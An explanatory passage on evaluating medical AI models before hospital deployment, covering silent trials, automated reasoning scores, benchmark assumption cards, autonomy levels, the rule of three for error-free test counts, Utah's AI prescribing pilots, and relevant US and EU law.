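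Silent running shows how well the model handles missing data and the hospital's own mix of patients. It also reveals practical problems early. Before any clinician at Penda Health in Nairobi had to deal with red alerts, a silent trial would have shown how many to expect.

One difficulty is that the records contain only what clinicians looked for. If the model flags a possible inflamed Meckel's diverticulum and nobody orders a scan, the hospital may never learn whether the model was right. Another difficulty is ethical. One patient in the Penda study died after the silent model had raised alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody knows whether seeing them would have saved the patient, but a hospital should decide beforehand when someone must tell the clinician about an alert.

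### Marking the reasoning automatically

Doctors can check a model's explanations for the step where it went wrong, but that takes a lot of their time. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tried to automate the work. They chose 500 hard questions from existing medical benchmarks, and medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to each answer. A second model, the judge, then read another model's explanation and decided whether it supported each of those steps:

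reasoning score = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

For the man without an appendix, the experts might list four steps: the pain suggests appendicitis, surgeons have removed his appendix, appendicitis is therefore very unlikely, and an inflamed Meckel's diverticulum can cause the same pain. An explanation that contains only the first step scores 0.25.

With the expert steps, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with experts' marks, depending on the model that wrote the explanations. Without them, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, so asking one model whether another has reasoned well is a poor test. Marking took about 52 minutes with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with about 62 hours for the experts, and cost less than a dollar.

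In the experts' view, about 15% of the steps that the automatic judge credited were still missing or wrong. In one case, the judge credited an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. Very small judge models gave scores that were far too high, averaging 0.70 to 0.89 for explanations that larger judges scored at about 0.52 to 0.55.

The models ranked differently on reasoning than on exam accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly (69.2%), but Google's much smaller MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score with only 38.4% of its answers correct. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning, and they did find correct answers with flawed explanations. The scoring method may also have favoured MedGemma, because it gives points for spelling out each step. A brief explanation loses points even if the model took the missing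 steps into account, and the method doesn't penalise extra, false steps.

An average over all steps is also a weak test of rigid reasoning, because a model could include three of the four steps for the man without an appendix, leave out the one that rules out appendicitis, and still score 0.75. A hospital that uses this method should report separately how often models miss the decisive step. The method also can't show whether the written steps produced the answer.

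### What a benchmark assumes

When a model does well on one test and badly on the next, the hospital needs to know why. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues proposed in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (May 2026) that the makers of every medical benchmark fill in a BenchmarkCard, a short list of questions about the benchmark's assumptions. A hospital would then note beside each answer whether the same is true of its planned use.

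They divide the assumptions into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversation with the model, such as who writes the messages and how complete those messages are. Researchers can test these assumptions by collecting realistic conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the user follows the advice, and testing them requires an experiment with people.

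Their main example is the study by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public asked chatbots about invented symptoms. Here is a shortened version of the card for the part where the models received the scenarios directly:

| Question | Type | Answer for the benchmark | Does it hold when the public uses the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Doctors | No, users write their own messages |
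| Is all the information there? | Task | Yes | Partly, since users may leave things out |
| One message or a conversation? | Task | One message | No, users have a conversation |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Outcome | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | Outcome | How often the model is right | No, the result also depends on what the user does |

The hospital then follows a procedure that Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation:

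1. Compare the card with the planned use and list the differences.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, for example messages that real patients have written.
3. Measure how far the model's score falls on those data, and improve the model if it falls a long way.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how little is already known about them.
5. Test the most important ones in a behavioural study or a randomized trial.

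For naming a relevant condition, the scores fell like this:

| What the researchers measured | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model given a complete description by a doctor | 95% | |
| Model given one message written by a user | 83% | 12 |
| Model in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 |
| User's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

The task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap (12 + 19), and the outcome assumptions account for the other 30. A better benchmark could therefore have revealed about half of the gap in advance, but finding the rest would have required studying what people do with the advice.

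This breakdown is approximate and comes from one study of models from 2024. Changing the assumptions in another order could shift points between the 12 and the 19, and the last 30 points are the remainder, so they include any unmeasured differences. Even the models alone scored only 56% on choosing the right level of care, so a hospital that wanted a triage tool could have rejected them on the benchmark score.

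A tool that clinicians like may not improve care, although people also commonly assume that it will. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. Help from a model led the workers to reconsider their tests and diagnoses and to write notes that got better ratings, but they became no better at testing the patients who needed it.

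The example card has no question about either weakness. A card for MedQA would need at least two more questions, about whether a model can decline to answer without scoring lower than one that guesses, and whether the score takes the model's confidence into account. For MedQA, the answer to both is no. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards lead hospitals to choose better systems.

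They respond to worries about cost by pointing out that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples. A sample that small can detect little more than a large average drop. With 100 conversations, a score of 83% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so even the 12-point loss in their example would be barely detectable.

### More autonomy, more evidence

The evidence a hospital needs also depends on what it allows a system to do. Ye and colleagues define four levels of autonomy and suggest what to test at each:

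| Level | What the system may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Explain general medical facts | Accurate, complete and readable answers |
| L1 | Extract and summarise information from records | Few omissions, with every statement traceable to its source |
| L2 | Give advice about a particular patient | Consistent reasoning, calibration, abstention, and rates of unsafe advice |
| L3 | Prepare orders or messages for a clinician to approve | Correct actions, and a log of what the system did and who approved it |

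Problems at a lower level carry over to the levels above. Ye and colleagues treat exam questions such as MedQA as evidence for L0 and L1 only, so even a score of 97% would not qualify a model to advise on a patient. Self-monitoring becomes a main requirement at L2, where they want developers to report error rates at different thresholds for deferring to a clinician and to break results down by patient group. They also want developers to check whether advice stays the same when a question is reworded, but a rigid model could pass that check with consistently wrong advice, and they do not propose a test with misleading familiar cues.

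Some researchers argue that a system with 99% accuracy on the 20% of cases it accepts is better than one with 80% accuracy on 80% of cases. In 1,000 cases, the first system would accept 200 and get two wrong, leaving 800 for clinicians. The second would accept 800 and get 160 wrong, leaving 200. The first system requires 600 more reviews and avoids 158 errors, or about 3.8 reviews per error avoided. If clinicians handle the reviewed cases correctly, the first system is better whenever avoiding an error is worth the effort of four reviews. Avoiding a missed appendicitis surely is, but avoiding a badly worded leaflet may not be.

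*Clinical Deployability* (Cabitza and Dragoni, 2026) proposes further conditions that have little to do with the model's answers. Its proposed dashboard has separate indicators for whether people can use the system safely, whether it fits into routine work and stays in use, and whether somebody can monitor its decisions and answer for its risks. Keeping the indicators separate prevents a good result in one area from hiding a bad one in another. The dashboard's designers have not yet tried it in a hospital.

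### How many clean cases are enough?

A test without any failures doesn't prove that failures never happen. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

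| Cases without a failure | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a hospital needs to test about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700 cases in all. mARC-QA has only 100 questions, so a system that answers them all correctly could still fail on up to 3% of similar questions.

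The cases also have to be independent, and repeats of the same few vignettes are not. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses about four textbook emergencies. If these were 128 independent cases, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2.3%. But they covered only four illnesses, and four successes out of four are too few to rule out that the system mishandles half of all such emergencies.

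A large test can still miss a fault that affects one kind of patient. Suppose a model fails on every patient whose history rules out the obvious diagnosis, and these patients make up 2% of the total. If it is right about everyone else, its accuracy is 98%, and the problem can't be seen from that figure alone. If they make up only 1 in 500, a test on 500 random patients has a 37% chance of including none of them. The hospital has to look for such cases deliberately and report the results for them separately. The rule of three then applies to each group, so the same assurance for ten groups takes 30,000 error-free cases instead of 3,000.

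### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, the digital health company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their health and prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of oversight:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
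| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician |

To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system must also never miss a "hard stop", a rule that bars it from treating certain patients, such as those who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. After a severe adverse event, all prescriptions go back to full review by physicians.

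Hard stops override the system's recommendations, so they protect patients from some of the harm that rigid reasoning could do. But they work only for dangers that someone anticipated, and only if the system has the relevant fact.

The small numbers in the first stage give limited assurance. If the physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Hard stops can be tested only on patients to whom one applies. If the system stops for all 20 such patients, it might still miss up to 14% of them in future.

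Monthly sampling is even less likely to catch a rare fault. Suppose the system treats 1,000 people a month and makes the same mistake with five of them. The chance that a 10% sample includes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Reports of side effects might reveal the mistake sooner, but not if patients merely get a cream that doesn't work.

The pilot is reasonable despite these small numbers because the stakes are low. The system can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin, and patients can reach a physician at any time. The stages would offer much weaker protection if the system were treating chest pain. In the pilot's second stage, the system issues prescriptions before any physician has seen them, which goes beyond the highest level of autonomy defined by Ye and colleagues.

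Companies must report how often their system refers patients to a physician, which is a form of abstention. The state could use these referrals to test self-monitoring by checking whether physicians disagree with the system more often in the cases it refers than in the cases it handles alone. Overall agreement rates don't show this difference, and they may be too high if physicians see the system's proposal before forming their own judgment.

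The problem of averages arose in an earlier pilot in Utah, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Under the original rule, a good record with common drugs could have led to lighter review for drugs that the system had hardly ever renewed.

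In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still checking every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's decisions generally matched those of physicians in the first five months. But the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the decisions, so the state has begun an independent review.

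### What the law requires

Neither US nor EU law specifically requires a test of self-monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, with some exceptions. The maker generally has to show that a new device is safe and effective for its intended use, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can ask for evidence about a product's confidence ratings, but the law doesn't prescribe a measure such as AUROC2.

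The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. For language models, the review requirement offers less protection than it seems to, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer.

Utah's agreements suspend only state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps Nolla subject to federal law and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the system's output causes. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal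 programme.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or if it triages patients in emergency care. The Act's duties for these systems do not apply yet. Once they do, makers must manage known risks, test the systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. The systems must also be robust and designed to help the people overseeing them notice faults and avoid trusting the output too readily.

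A system with unreliable confidence or rigid reasoning could fail to meet several of these duties, but the Act doesn't mention calibration, abstention or misleading cues. Makers and the bodies that write technical standards will largely decide which measures to use. If they choose accuracy alone, a system could meet its stated target even if no one has tested whether it recognises its own errors.

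### The harm done by waiting

Testing takes time and money. The experts who marked explanations for Zhou and colleagues spent about 7.4 minutes on each. At that pace, one doctor would need about 370 hours to mark 3,000 cases. The first stage of Nolla's pilot also saves no physician time, because two physicians check decisions that one would normally make.

Meanwhile, patients go without any benefit the system could bring. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, defends the pilots by citing long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, adds that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases would have more time for melanoma. Fadul also says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch. That would be enough to detect quite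 rare faults, but the test's value depends on how closely the cases resembled real patients and how many the system got wrong.

Whether delaying a tool for a silent trial does more harm than good depends on how likely a serious fault is. In an invented example, a tool is used on 1,000 patients a month and prevents harm to five of them. A silent trial on 3,000 patients would take three months, so if the tool is sound, the delay would harm 15 people. If the tool has a hidden fault that harms 20 patients a month, and nobody would notice for a year without the trial, skipping the trial would harm a net 12 × (20 − 5) = 180 people. With these numbers, the trial is worth the delay if the chance of such a fault is above about 8%.

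The calculation also requires an estimate of the benefit, which is often as uncertain as the risk. For example, unless AI Consult's effect on patients' health has been measured, nobody can say how many people a delay in Kenya would have harmed. The tests on written cases are easier to justify because a hospital can run them while negotiating the contract.
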